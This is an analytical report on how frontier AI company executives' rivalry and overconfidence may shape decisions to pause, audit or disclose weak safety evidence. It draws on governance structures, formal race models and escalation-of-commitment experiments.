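# Executive competitive identity and risk judgment at frontier AI companies

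## The question, the people who decide and the terms

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In late 2026 the leading American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), SpaceX (through SpaceXAI, formerly the separate company xAI) and Meta. Some of them warn the public that their technology could do very great harm. Anthropic, for example, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock-market listing, as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

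At each company, a few executives and directors decide whether to train a model, release it, hold it back or let outsiders examine it. Several of these people are open adversaries. In early 2026, according to Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point*, OpenAI's Sam Altman called an Anthropic commercial "dishonest", while xAI founder Elon Musk was pursuing two lawsuits against Altman. The question is whether leaders who treat conceding as losing are less willing to make concessions for safety and, if so, which arrangements of votes, boards and committees make up for it. No study has measured this directly in an AI company. The evidence comes from formal models, laboratory experiments, data on other industries, official inquiries, testimony and the companies' own decisions.

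### Three concessions

An outsider worried about safety can ask a company to pause, let auditors in, or admit that its evidence of safety is weak.

A pause is a decision to stop or delay the training, internal use or release of a model for safety reasons. The company loses time, which competitors can use. Most frontier companies describe the conditions for a pause in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under this framework an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls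 OpenAI can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. It has that power under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general.

Anthropic's arrangements are less explicit. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a question. At Google, Koray Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of the Gemini models and reports to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but it is not clear who gives final approval. At SpaceX and Meta, the chief executive holds enough votes to elect the board, so no director could hold out for long against a release the chief executive wanted.

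In an external audit, people whom a company does not employ examine its models or safety claims. Unless a law or a court compels access, someone inside the company has to grant it and decide what the auditors may see and publish. By default, management makes these decisions, under whatever supervision the board exercises. OpenAI's committee can require changes to safety procedures, and that power seems broad enough to cover an outside review. An audit delays a company less than a pause does, but the company gives up more control because it no longer decides alone what the public learns about its weak points.

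Admitting that safety evidence is weak means stating that the tests on a particular model do not establish what the company would like them to. This differs from warning that AI in general is dangerous, which companies often do and which can even advertise the power of the product. Listing documents show how much the two can differ. A prospectus has to set out risks, and in the United States the chief executive and a majority of the directors sign the registration statement that contains it. Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". For a safety report on a single model, the people who write it and the executive who approves it decide what to admit, at a lower level of the company.

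### Who leads and who controls the five companies

A company is founder-led if a founder is its chief executive. It is founder-controlled if a founder controls it through votes or the power to appoint directors. A company can be either without the other, as the situation in late 2026 shows.

| Company | Chief executive | Who can elect most of the board | Founder-led | Founder-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
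| OpenAI | Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | In part |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, voting together | No | Yes, jointly |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Elon Musk | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time (OpenAI, *Our structure*). When the company took this form in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%, but the Foundation's control comes from special voting rights, not the size of its stake. The two boards overlap heavily. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Altman sits on the Foundation's board, which supervises him.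 Two partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed to its board and to that committee in September 2026. Both attend the company's board only as non-voting observers. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) puts most weight on another term of the 2025 settlement, which requires directors making safety and security decisions to consider only the company's mission and not stockholders' financial interests. Altman remains chief executive, but his co-founder Greg Brockman runs daily operations, according to a report in The Verge cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This matters for any theory about leaders' personalities because the chief executive may not be the person who makes a given decision.

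Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a structure that splits control of its board. A single "Class F" share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. That vote fills three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters report, names two directors on the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive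 of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Observers disagree about how firmly the trust holds its majority. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such override in the charter in force before the listing, but presumed that one exists in the trust's agreement, which is not public. According to the post, one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. The vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority, at three against three, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

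In August 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had led it since, became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He handed day-to-day operations to Kavukcuoglu and kept an advisory role, according to the memos to staff from Pichai and Hassabis published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Neither Pichai nor Kavukcuoglu founded either company, but two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held a little over half of Alphabet's votes at the end of 2024.

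Musk folded xAI into SpaceX earlier in 2026. In October he said that the unit, SpaceXAI, would be renamed SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Musk had set no date for the change (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*), and this report uses the older name. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended draft prospectus, Musk elects a majority of the board for as long as he holds most of the votes in one class of shares, and the rest for as long as he holds most of the votes overall. Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting power, according to an item on the investor site Webull.

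Having formal control differs from exercising it in practice. OpenAI's board used its right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

### Competitive identity and its neighbours

An executive has a competitive identity when their sense of self depends on beating particular rivals, so that conceding to them feels like a personal loss. Suppose an executive would accept a three-month delay that let an obscure start-up release first, but would refuse the same delay if it let an old rival do so, even though the lost sales would be equal. The term is meant to describe that difference.

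Rivalry is a broader concept than competitive identity. It is competition with a particular opponent that matters more to the competitor than the prize alone explains, and it can exist between companies, teams or individuals. Competitive identity belongs to one person and concerns what losing would mean for their sense of who they are. Race models describe mathematically how competitors can trade safety for speed, and they include a related quantity called enmity, which is how much less a competitor values a rival's safe success than its own. A competitor with high enmity considers a rival's safe victory nearly as bad as a disaster.

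Overconfidence is a mistake in judgment, and a person can make it with no rival in view. Psychologists divide it into three forms.

- Overestimation is rating one's own performance too high. A safety team that believes its tests catch nine dangerous behaviours in ten, when they catch six, overestimates.
- Overplacement is rating one's rank among others too high. In an experiment that Huang, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Optimism or Over-Precision*, describe, 77% of the participants judged themselves safer drivers than average.
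- Overprecision is holding beliefs with too much certainty. When finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's return on the American stock market, the ranges contained it only 36.3% of the time.

A person can show one form of overconfidence without another, and researchers have often confused them. Huang and colleagues cite a complaint by the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy that the most popular way of studying overconfidence confounds overestimation with overprecision. An AI executive who overestimates how good the company's safety tests are may welcome an audit, expecting to pass it. One who is too sure that their beliefs are accurate may see no use for an audit, because there seems to be little left to find out. A leader with a strong competitive identity could judge the risk correctly and still refuse an audit because of who would gain from the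 concession.

Narcissism combines an inflated view of oneself with a need for admiration. A narcissistic executive might readily call a pause if it brought praise as the industry's responsible statesman, even if a competitor moved ahead. Appetite for risk is a willingness to accept known odds. An executive who would release a model with a 5% chance of serious failure in a market with no competitors has a large appetite for risk, but that choice isn't evidence about competitive identity. Ordinary ambition is the wish to achieve something large, and someone else's success need not spoil it. A founder who wants to cure a disease with AI, and would be pleased if a competitor did it first, is ambitious in this sense.

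Escalation of commitment means putting more into a chosen course after evidence that it is failing, as when a company responds to a bad safety result by adding staff to the same launch and keeping the date. It is a pattern of behaviour that could follow from several of these traits.

Competitive identity has no accepted scale. Questionnaires on competitiveness measure how much people care about winning in general, so they are a poor guide to how someone regards a particular opponent, and chief executives seldom fill them in for researchers. Most studies therefore measure something close to competitive identity. Economists infer overconfidence from how long chief executives hold their stock options, and laboratory researchers create brief rivalries and observe how they affect decisions. Journalists use looser categories. Axios divided AI chief executives into cautious "researchers" and fast-moving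 "entrepreneurs", with Altman and Musk among the latter, but a division by career and public manner cannot show what either man would give up to avoid losing. These substitutes support conclusions about competitive identity only as far as they resemble it.

### The structural explanation

The main rival hypothesis, the structural explanation, is that markets, investors and states would push any leader to race, whatever their personality. A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to competitors that continue. Its investors object, and its government may fear that a foreign competitor will take the lead.

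Anthropic's listing documents give an example of such pressure. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept evaluators inside its offices but will not slow down unilaterally, and says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all of it for computing capacity and infrastructure. A short pause would still be possible, since the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale. The later commitments are a stronger constraint because only continued growth can pay for them, and they would also bind any successor to Amodei.

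The two explanations predict many of the same events, including haste, so haste alone is evidence for neither. They differ on what should happen when the leader changes but the pressure remains. If structure explains a company's conduct, the new leader should make about the same concessions as the old one; if identity matters, conduct should change with the person. The change of leader at Google comes close to such a test. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post while a major Gemini model was months behind schedule and OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard. But he stayed on as an adviser, Pichai remained above the unit throughout, and the pressure may have helped cause the change. Pichai's memo told staff that they "have to accelerate all this work", so a faster pace afterwards could reflect the instruction, the new leader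 or the competition.

A cleaner comparison would examine how the same leader handles concessions that benefit different parties. The structural explanation predicts that a company's willingness to concede depends on how much it would lose, regardless of who gains. Competitive identity predicts extra reluctance when a personal adversary gains. SpaceX's dealings with its competitors are suggestive. The company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). The reported name suggests that selling was an admission of defeat, but SpaceX still sells to them, so revenue or spare capacity outweighed any wish to deny competitors computing power. The case would be more informative if SpaceX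 had turned down an equally good offer from OpenAI, the company at the centre of Musk's quarrel with Altman. It also involves a commercial concession, which a company may make more readily than a safety one.

It would also help to see how a leader responds to a proposed pause that binds every competitor and that outsiders can verify. Such a pause removes most of the commercial reason to refuse, so if the structural explanation is right, leaders should accept it. A leader attached to beating a rival should care about the companies' ranking when the pause begins, and should resist more when behind. A leader's advance statement that they would stop if everyone stopped is weak evidence, because the leader gives up nothing until the others agree.

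The explanations may also be connected. Huang and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor that managers who underestimate risk take larger gambles, so they are over-represented among the biggest winners and rise to the top more often. If competition similarly promotes people who cannot bear to lose, the structure of the industry would determine which personalities lead it. A study that compared only people who had already reached the top would then find them too similar to show that personality matters.

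## Formal models of racing, overconfidence and the decision to stop

A leader may refuse to pause because they hate losing to a rival, overrate their company's safety work, or expect the rival to be careless. A formal model treats each of these as a separate variable, so researchers can work out when they would lead to different decisions. Estimating these variables for real executives requires other evidence.

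### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

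A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss from the added risk of disaster if the team wins is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if this value is 1 or more.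 More enmity and more teams both lower safety. A high µ raises it, because capability then decides the race and a team gains little by reducing safety.

Knowledge of capabilities changes the result. If each team knows only its own, weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 it chooses a safety level of 0.8 at e = 0.5, but only 0.4 at e = 1. For µ = 1 the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

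| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Adding teams increases the danger in every row of the table, except at higher values of µ when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

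The result about information is easy to misapply to audits. It concerns knowledge of who is ahead, which an auditor can keep private while reporting on a company's precautions. The result also assumes that teams choose once and cannot adjust later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment in response to each other. Secrecy is harmful in their model because a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more tempting.

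Enmity is also broader than competitive identity. Lost revenue, fear of what a rival would do with powerful AI and personal humiliation would all raise e. In the model, racing therefore becomes more dangerous when losing hurts more, whatever the reason.

### A leader's choice between continuing and pausing

In a simpler case with the same payoffs, the leader of one of two companies must either continue or pause. If the leader continues, the company wins and its AI is safe with probability s, so continuing is worth s. Pausing lets the rival win with an AI that is safe with probability r, which is worth r(1 − e) to the leader. The leader therefore continues when s exceeds r(1 − e).

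This simplified setup assumes that a pause always loses the race, never makes the company's own AI model safer, and causes no reaction from the rival. It also assumes that the leader decides only once and takes s as given, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level.

If the rival is fairly careful (r = 0.9), a leader without enmity continues only if s is above 0.90. This threshold falls to 0.45 at e = 0.5 and to 0.09 at e = 0.9. A leader with an enmity of 0.9 would go ahead with a model that had an 85% chance of causing a disaster, even though the rival's model would have only a 10% chance.

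Overconfidence raises the leader's estimate of s. At e = 0.5, a leader whose model has a true s of 0.30 should pause, because 0.30 is below 0.45. A leader who believes that s is 0.60 will continue instead, and gets an expected payoff of 0.30 rather than 0.45, which is a loss even by their own values. An error of this size changes the decision only when enmity, e, is between one third and two thirds. Below that range the leader pauses at either value of s, and above it the leader continues at either value.

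High enmity is an extreme attitude here, because a disaster has a payoff of 0. At e = 0.9, losing to a safe rival is nine-tenths as bad as a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause, and allows a catastrophe to be worse than victory is good. If a disaster in the company model likewise has a payoff of −D, the leader continues when s exceeds r(1 − e/(1 + D)). With r and e both at 0.9, increasing D from 0 to 9 raises the required s from 0.09 to about 0.82. A leader who regards a catastrophe as far worse than defeat should thus decide almost as a leader without enmity would.

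But a terrible outcome restrains a leader only if pausing makes it less likely. When s equals r, any enmity above zero is enough reason to continue, however large D is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar effect in a race between powers, where the catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically and so does not affect the choice between waiting and deploying. An executive who thinks that someone equally dangerous will build the same system anyway can therefore go ahead despite greatly fearing the result.

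### What an audit is worth to a leader

Information helps a decision only if some possible result would change it. Suppose an audit will find that s is either 0.20 or 0.95, and r is again 0.9. At e = 0.9, the leader needs an s of only 0.09 to continue. Both results exceed that, so the leader would continue either way and sees no value in the audit.

At e = 0.5 the leader needs at least 0.45 to continue, so would pause after a finding of 0.20. If the leader considers the two findings equally likely, continuing without an audit is worth 0.575, the average of 0.20 and 0.95. With an audit, the leader continues after the good finding, for 0.95, and pauses after the bad one, for 0.45. The average is 0.70, so the audit is worth 0.125. It is worth only 0.025 to a leader without enmity, who would pause without an audit and continue only after a good finding. The audit's value falls to zero once enmity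 reaches about 0.78.

Overprecision reduces the audit's value but doesn't eliminate it. If the leader with e = 0.5 is 95% sure of the good finding, the audit is worth 0.0125, a tenth as much as before. Even a modest delay or embarrassment would then outweigh it. Making audits quicker and less embarrassing could therefore persuade an overconfident leader to accept one, but not a leader whose enmity is so high that no finding would change the decision.

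The calculation treats an audit only as a condition for release. An audit can also find faults that engineers can fix, and even a leader with very high enmity wants a better chance of succeeding safely. The model therefore predicts that such leaders will welcome private testing that improves the product and resist audits whose results could delay a release.

Publication also has a drawback, because rivals can read the results. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a company that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by patching software. But a rival may infer that the company is ahead, since advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, and speed up in response. A company with a valuable lead loses more when that happens, so it stays silent more often. Companies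 in the model do this without disliking their rivals, so silence about a danger is weak evidence of competitive identity.

Ding also finds that, over a wide range, doubling what a company gains from issuing a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one leads rivals to speed up, so warnings followed by acceleration become four times as frequent. A confidential reporting channel can reduce this effect. But when a company reports only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings lower the overall risk, even though rivals sometimes speed up.

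### Overconfident chief executives and the boards that choose them

Economists modelled overconfident chief executives well before the AI race. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) consider a chief executive who wants to serve the shareholders but overestimates the returns on new projects. Returns diminish as investment grows, so a rational executive stops when the last dollar invested brings back one dollar. An executive who overestimates returns by 25% keeps investing until the last dollar brings back 80 cents, because they expect it to bring back a dollar.

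The extent of this overinvestment depends on where the money comes from. An executive with plenty of cash invests as much as the mistaken estimate suggests. One who must sell shares thinks the market underprices them and that selling gives value away, and so invests less than planned, though still too much. *Behavioral CEOs*, by Malmendier and Tate, presents a later version of the model that separates overestimating new projects from overestimating the existing company. In this version, an executive who overrates the existing company more than the new projects, and has to issue shares, may invest too little.

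The brake in this model is disagreement between the executive and the market. If investors share the executive's optimism, they pay a price the executive considers fair, and the brake fails. When a frontier AI company has just raised a very large sum, as Anthropic did when it listed, the brake does not apply until the cash runs down.

Malmendier and Tate conclude that better incentives and fuller disclosure may not be enough, because an overconfident executive already believes the investment is good for shareholders. They suggest a more active board or limits on the use of internal funds. For safety decisions, the equivalent would be a board that forms its own estimate of s instead of relying on the chief executive's.

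Whether a board would want to do that depends partly on why it chose this person. According to Goel and Thakor's *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (2008), a board that seeks only to maximise the company's value is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one, because overconfident managers take bigger gambles. In a hypothetical case, two equally large groups of managers have the same average results, but the overconfident group's results vary 1.5 times as widely as the cautious group's. If promotion requires results at least two of the cautious group's standard deviations above the average, about 9% of the overconfident managers and 2% of the cautious ones qualify, so about four in five of those who qualify are overconfident.

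The board in this model has some reason to accept an overconfident chief executive. A chief executive who dislikes risk turns down some projects that shareholders would want, and moderate overconfidence offsets that caution. Too much overconfidence reduces the company's value, and the board fires executives who are far too confident or far too timid. The model also predicts that overconfident chief executives invest too little in producing information, which fits the audit example, where the audit was worth nine-tenths less to a leader who was almost sure of the result.

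The model only partly fits frontier AI companies. Boards did not promote Altman, Amodei, Musk or Zuckerberg through the ranks, although investors and the market may have selected founders in a similar way. The model also relies on a board that can dismiss an executive who is too overconfident. At SpaceX and Meta, the chief executive elects the board, so that limit on overconfidence is missing.

### Enmity or a careless rival

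A leader with no enmity who thinks the rival careless, with r = 0.1, continues whenever s is above 0.10. A leader with an enmity of 0.9 who thinks the rival careful, with r = 0.9, continues whenever s is above 0.09. Their decisions differ only if s is between 0.09 and 0.10, and both would turn down the audit that could find 0.20 or 0.95. The choice depends on r and e only through the product r(1 − e), so an outsider who sees the choice cannot tell how much it reflects fear of the rival's carelessness and how much it reflects dislike of losing.

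Studies of other companies have a similar difficulty. The usual measure of overconfidence, how long an executive holds stock options, can also reflect other motives. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) therefore uses detailed personality assessments to examine what the measure captures.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that pass through the period of fastest progress in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the accumulated hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the risk explain why the laboratories would forgo only 0.0075 of that reduction. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for a commercial prize, and sets the strength of that contest so that the laboratories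 choose the assumed speed. The calibration shows that profit-seeking laboratories with no personal animosity could race this hard. But the contest's share is whatever the other two factors leave unexplained, and executives who hated losing or underestimated the hazard would produce the same remainder.

A leader's statements about the stakes somewhat narrow the possible explanations for continuing. If a disaster is much worse than losing, with D = 9, the leader with high enmity and a careful rival needs an s of about 0.82, while the leader who fears a careless rival still needs only 0.10. An executive who sincerely describes AI as a threat to humanity and continues with weak safety evidence therefore probably has a low opinion of rivals or a high opinion of the company's own work.

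A low opinion of rivals can be justified. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that competitors will cut precautions, and in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which the stronger state pauses but the weaker one keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. So a company with a narrow lead over a struggling competitor has some reason to worry.

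However, r should measure how careful the rival would be after the leader paused, which the rival's conduct during the race predicts poorly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. If a rival's r is 0.1 during the race but would rise to 0.5 once the pressure eased, a leader with no enmity and an s of 0.30 should pause. The leader would wrongly continue if it considered only the rival's present behaviour. In Gan's result, rivals slow down only part of the way when one laboratory holds back, which limits how much a pause would ease the race.

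A rival may also fear disaster out of self-interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. That firm may find it profitable to race to a certain distance beyond the safe level and then pause until safety research or the other firm catches up. The model compares two patterns, racing and mutual pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only mutual pacing is when the risk is high. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects restraint. The outcome in that range therefore depends on the leaders' beliefs about each other as well as on the structure of the competition.

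*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and that poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will quit first. A leader who cannot bear to concede is badly suited to such a contest, but one who could accept conceding might also hold out because nobody can verify that the rival has stopped.

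A leader's belief that rivals are careless is self-serving when the leader holds it because it justifies continuing development. One sign is a double standard, such as accepting the company's own tests as proof of safety while dismissing similar tests by a competitor. Another is that more leaders hold the belief than can be right. If five chief executives each think their own company is the most careful, at least four are wrong.

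The belief should also respond to evidence. Suppose two leaders each have an s of 0.60, but one has no enmity and fears a careless rival, while the other has an enmity of 0.9. If a trustworthy auditor reports that the rival's r is 0.9, the leader without enmity should pause, because the required s rises from 0.10 to 0.90. The leader with high enmity continues. Before the report, a leader without enmity who thought an r of 0.1 or 0.9 equally likely would value an audit of the rival at 0.15, more than an audit of their own model was worth in any of the earlier examples. Such a leader has good reason to propose audits of both companies, and to accept some disadvantage to their own company in return. Demanding an inspection of the rival alone is weak evidence of concern about safety, since a leader who merely wants to win would also welcome a delay to a competitor.

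## Laboratory experiments on escalation, rivalry and the wish to win

Formal models can assume that a leader hates losing to a rival, but experiments can test the effect of rivalry by giving some people a rival and comparing their decisions with those of people who face the same choice without one. They can test the effect of responsibility for a failing plan in the same way. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, a difference between the groups shows the effect of the situation rather than of personality. But most participants are students or online volunteers, and many make decisions about imaginary money.

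### Staw's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

The psychologist Barry Staw started research on escalation of commitment with *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He gave 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois a description of a company with falling income and $10 million to invest in one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some participants chose the division themselves, while others read that a financial officer had chosen it. They all saw results for the next five years. In the good-news version, the chosen division had returned to profit and the other had continued to decline, and in the bad-news version the reverse had happened. Participants then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured escalation by how much they gave the division chosen at the start.

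Participants who had made the first choice and then received bad news gave that division about $13.1 million, far more than any other group. Staw attributed this to self-justification, arguing that they put in more money to prove they had been right, because withdrawing would have meant admitting a mistake.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, ran the same task with 400 adults recruited online. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars, that each group sent to the division chosen at the start.

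| Who made the first choice | News | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Bad | 13.1 | 8.4 |
| The participant | Good | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Someone else | Bad | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Someone else | Good | 8.4 | 9.0 |

On average, participants still gave about $2 million more to a division they had chosen than others gave to one they had inherited. But bad news now reduced the amount, and responsibility did not have a larger effect after bad news than after good. The most important comparison for escalation is between the two groups that received bad news. They differed by $1.4 million, which the paper does not list among the statistically significant differences between pairs of groups.

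Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no effect of responsibility. They recruited 425 Polish speakers and kept 365 after removing those who finished in under 200 seconds or took more than 3,000. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well (p = 0.018). Whether they had chosen the division themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.828), and the two factors did not interact (p = 0.704). The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. Staw's participants gave more after bad news, so the result on good and bad news is the opposite of his, although Białek and colleagues describe it as consistent.

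Dhanda and colleagues suggest that the Polish translation may explain the failure. Another possible reason is that Białek and colleagues did not ask participants who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, as Staw had. They dropped this step because writing improves memory of the information, which could produce an effect of its own. But explaining a decision may be part of why people stick to it. In this respect, an executive who has defended a launch to staff, directors and investors is more like Staw's participants than the Polish ones. Boredom is a less likely explanation for the failure, because only 11% of the Polish participants took the easy option of splitting the money equally.

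Results had been uneven for decades. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only people who were responsible for the first decision and then received bad news, and found no escalation. Some participants cut funding to the division they had chosen. People who tend to repress threatening information and people who believe that they control what happens to them were unmoved by the bad news and split the money roughly equally. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they had made the first investment.

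Even where responsibility has an effect, the cause may be a preference for the chosen option rather than the need to save face. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey point out in *Preference-based escalation* that people who choose an option usually think it is the better one, whereas some of those who inherit it would have chosen differently. The first group will therefore invest more on average. The results of Dhanda and colleagues fit this account, since their participants favoured their own choices after good news too. Similarly, an executive may resist a pause because they still believe in the model, and a successor who shared that belief would also resist.

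The evidence for a link with personality is also thin. Dhanda and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier finding that responsibility and the prospect of regret make people persist with a $10 bet on when a bus will arrive. Among that study's 568 participants, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings) did not predict who would persist.

### Money already spent and work nearly finished

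Other causes of escalation have stronger support than personal responsibility. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people are more likely to continue when they have already spent money and time. An earlier meta-analysis of 20 laboratory experiments found a large average effect of past spending, though it varied widely between experiments. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large and 0.5 medium. Responsibility made a difference of 0.41 in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, so past spending appears to be the stronger influence.

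A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover, and in theory it should not affect what people do next. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 measurements of its influence. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. Sunk costs affected both. Decisions about unfinished projects are the better comparison for a pause, but the results for them are harder to interpret because many of the experiments changed other things along with the money spent.

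One of those things is closeness to completion, since a project that has used 90% of its budget is usually almost finished too. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two separately in experiments published in 1993, and people responded to how much work remained and hardly at all to how much money had been spent.

Finishing a project that will lose money overall can be sensible. Suppose a company has spent $900 million on a $1 billion training run and now expects the model to earn only $300 million. The project will lose $700 million overall, but spending the last $100 million will bring in $300 million, so on commercial grounds the company should finish. A chief executive who had opposed the project would make the same choice. When a company tests a model for dangers just before release, any bad news comes when stopping looks most wasteful. Continuing at that stage is therefore poor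 evidence that a leader is attached to the original decision. Outsiders would learn more from how the leader responds to a test halfway through training.

### The wish to win

Staw's task has no opponent. In *Towards a Competitive Arousal Model of Decision-Making* (2005), Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied what an opponent adds, combining data from live and internet auctions with a laboratory experiment. Rivalry, time pressure and an audience can produce what they call competitive arousal, an excitement that impairs judgment and leads people to bid too much. They also found support for ordinary escalation as a cause of overbidding.

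In *The Desire to Win* (2010), Malhotra tried to isolate the wish to win. Online bidders answered questions about their motives during their auctions. Those who faced both head-to-head competition and time pressure reported a stronger wish to win even when winning was costly and brought no later advantage. Malhotra then varied the wording of the emails telling bidders they had been outbid. Messages that emphasised competition led to more bids, but only when bidders faced both conditions. In a laboratory experiment, the wish to win accounted for the effect of those conditions on overbidding.

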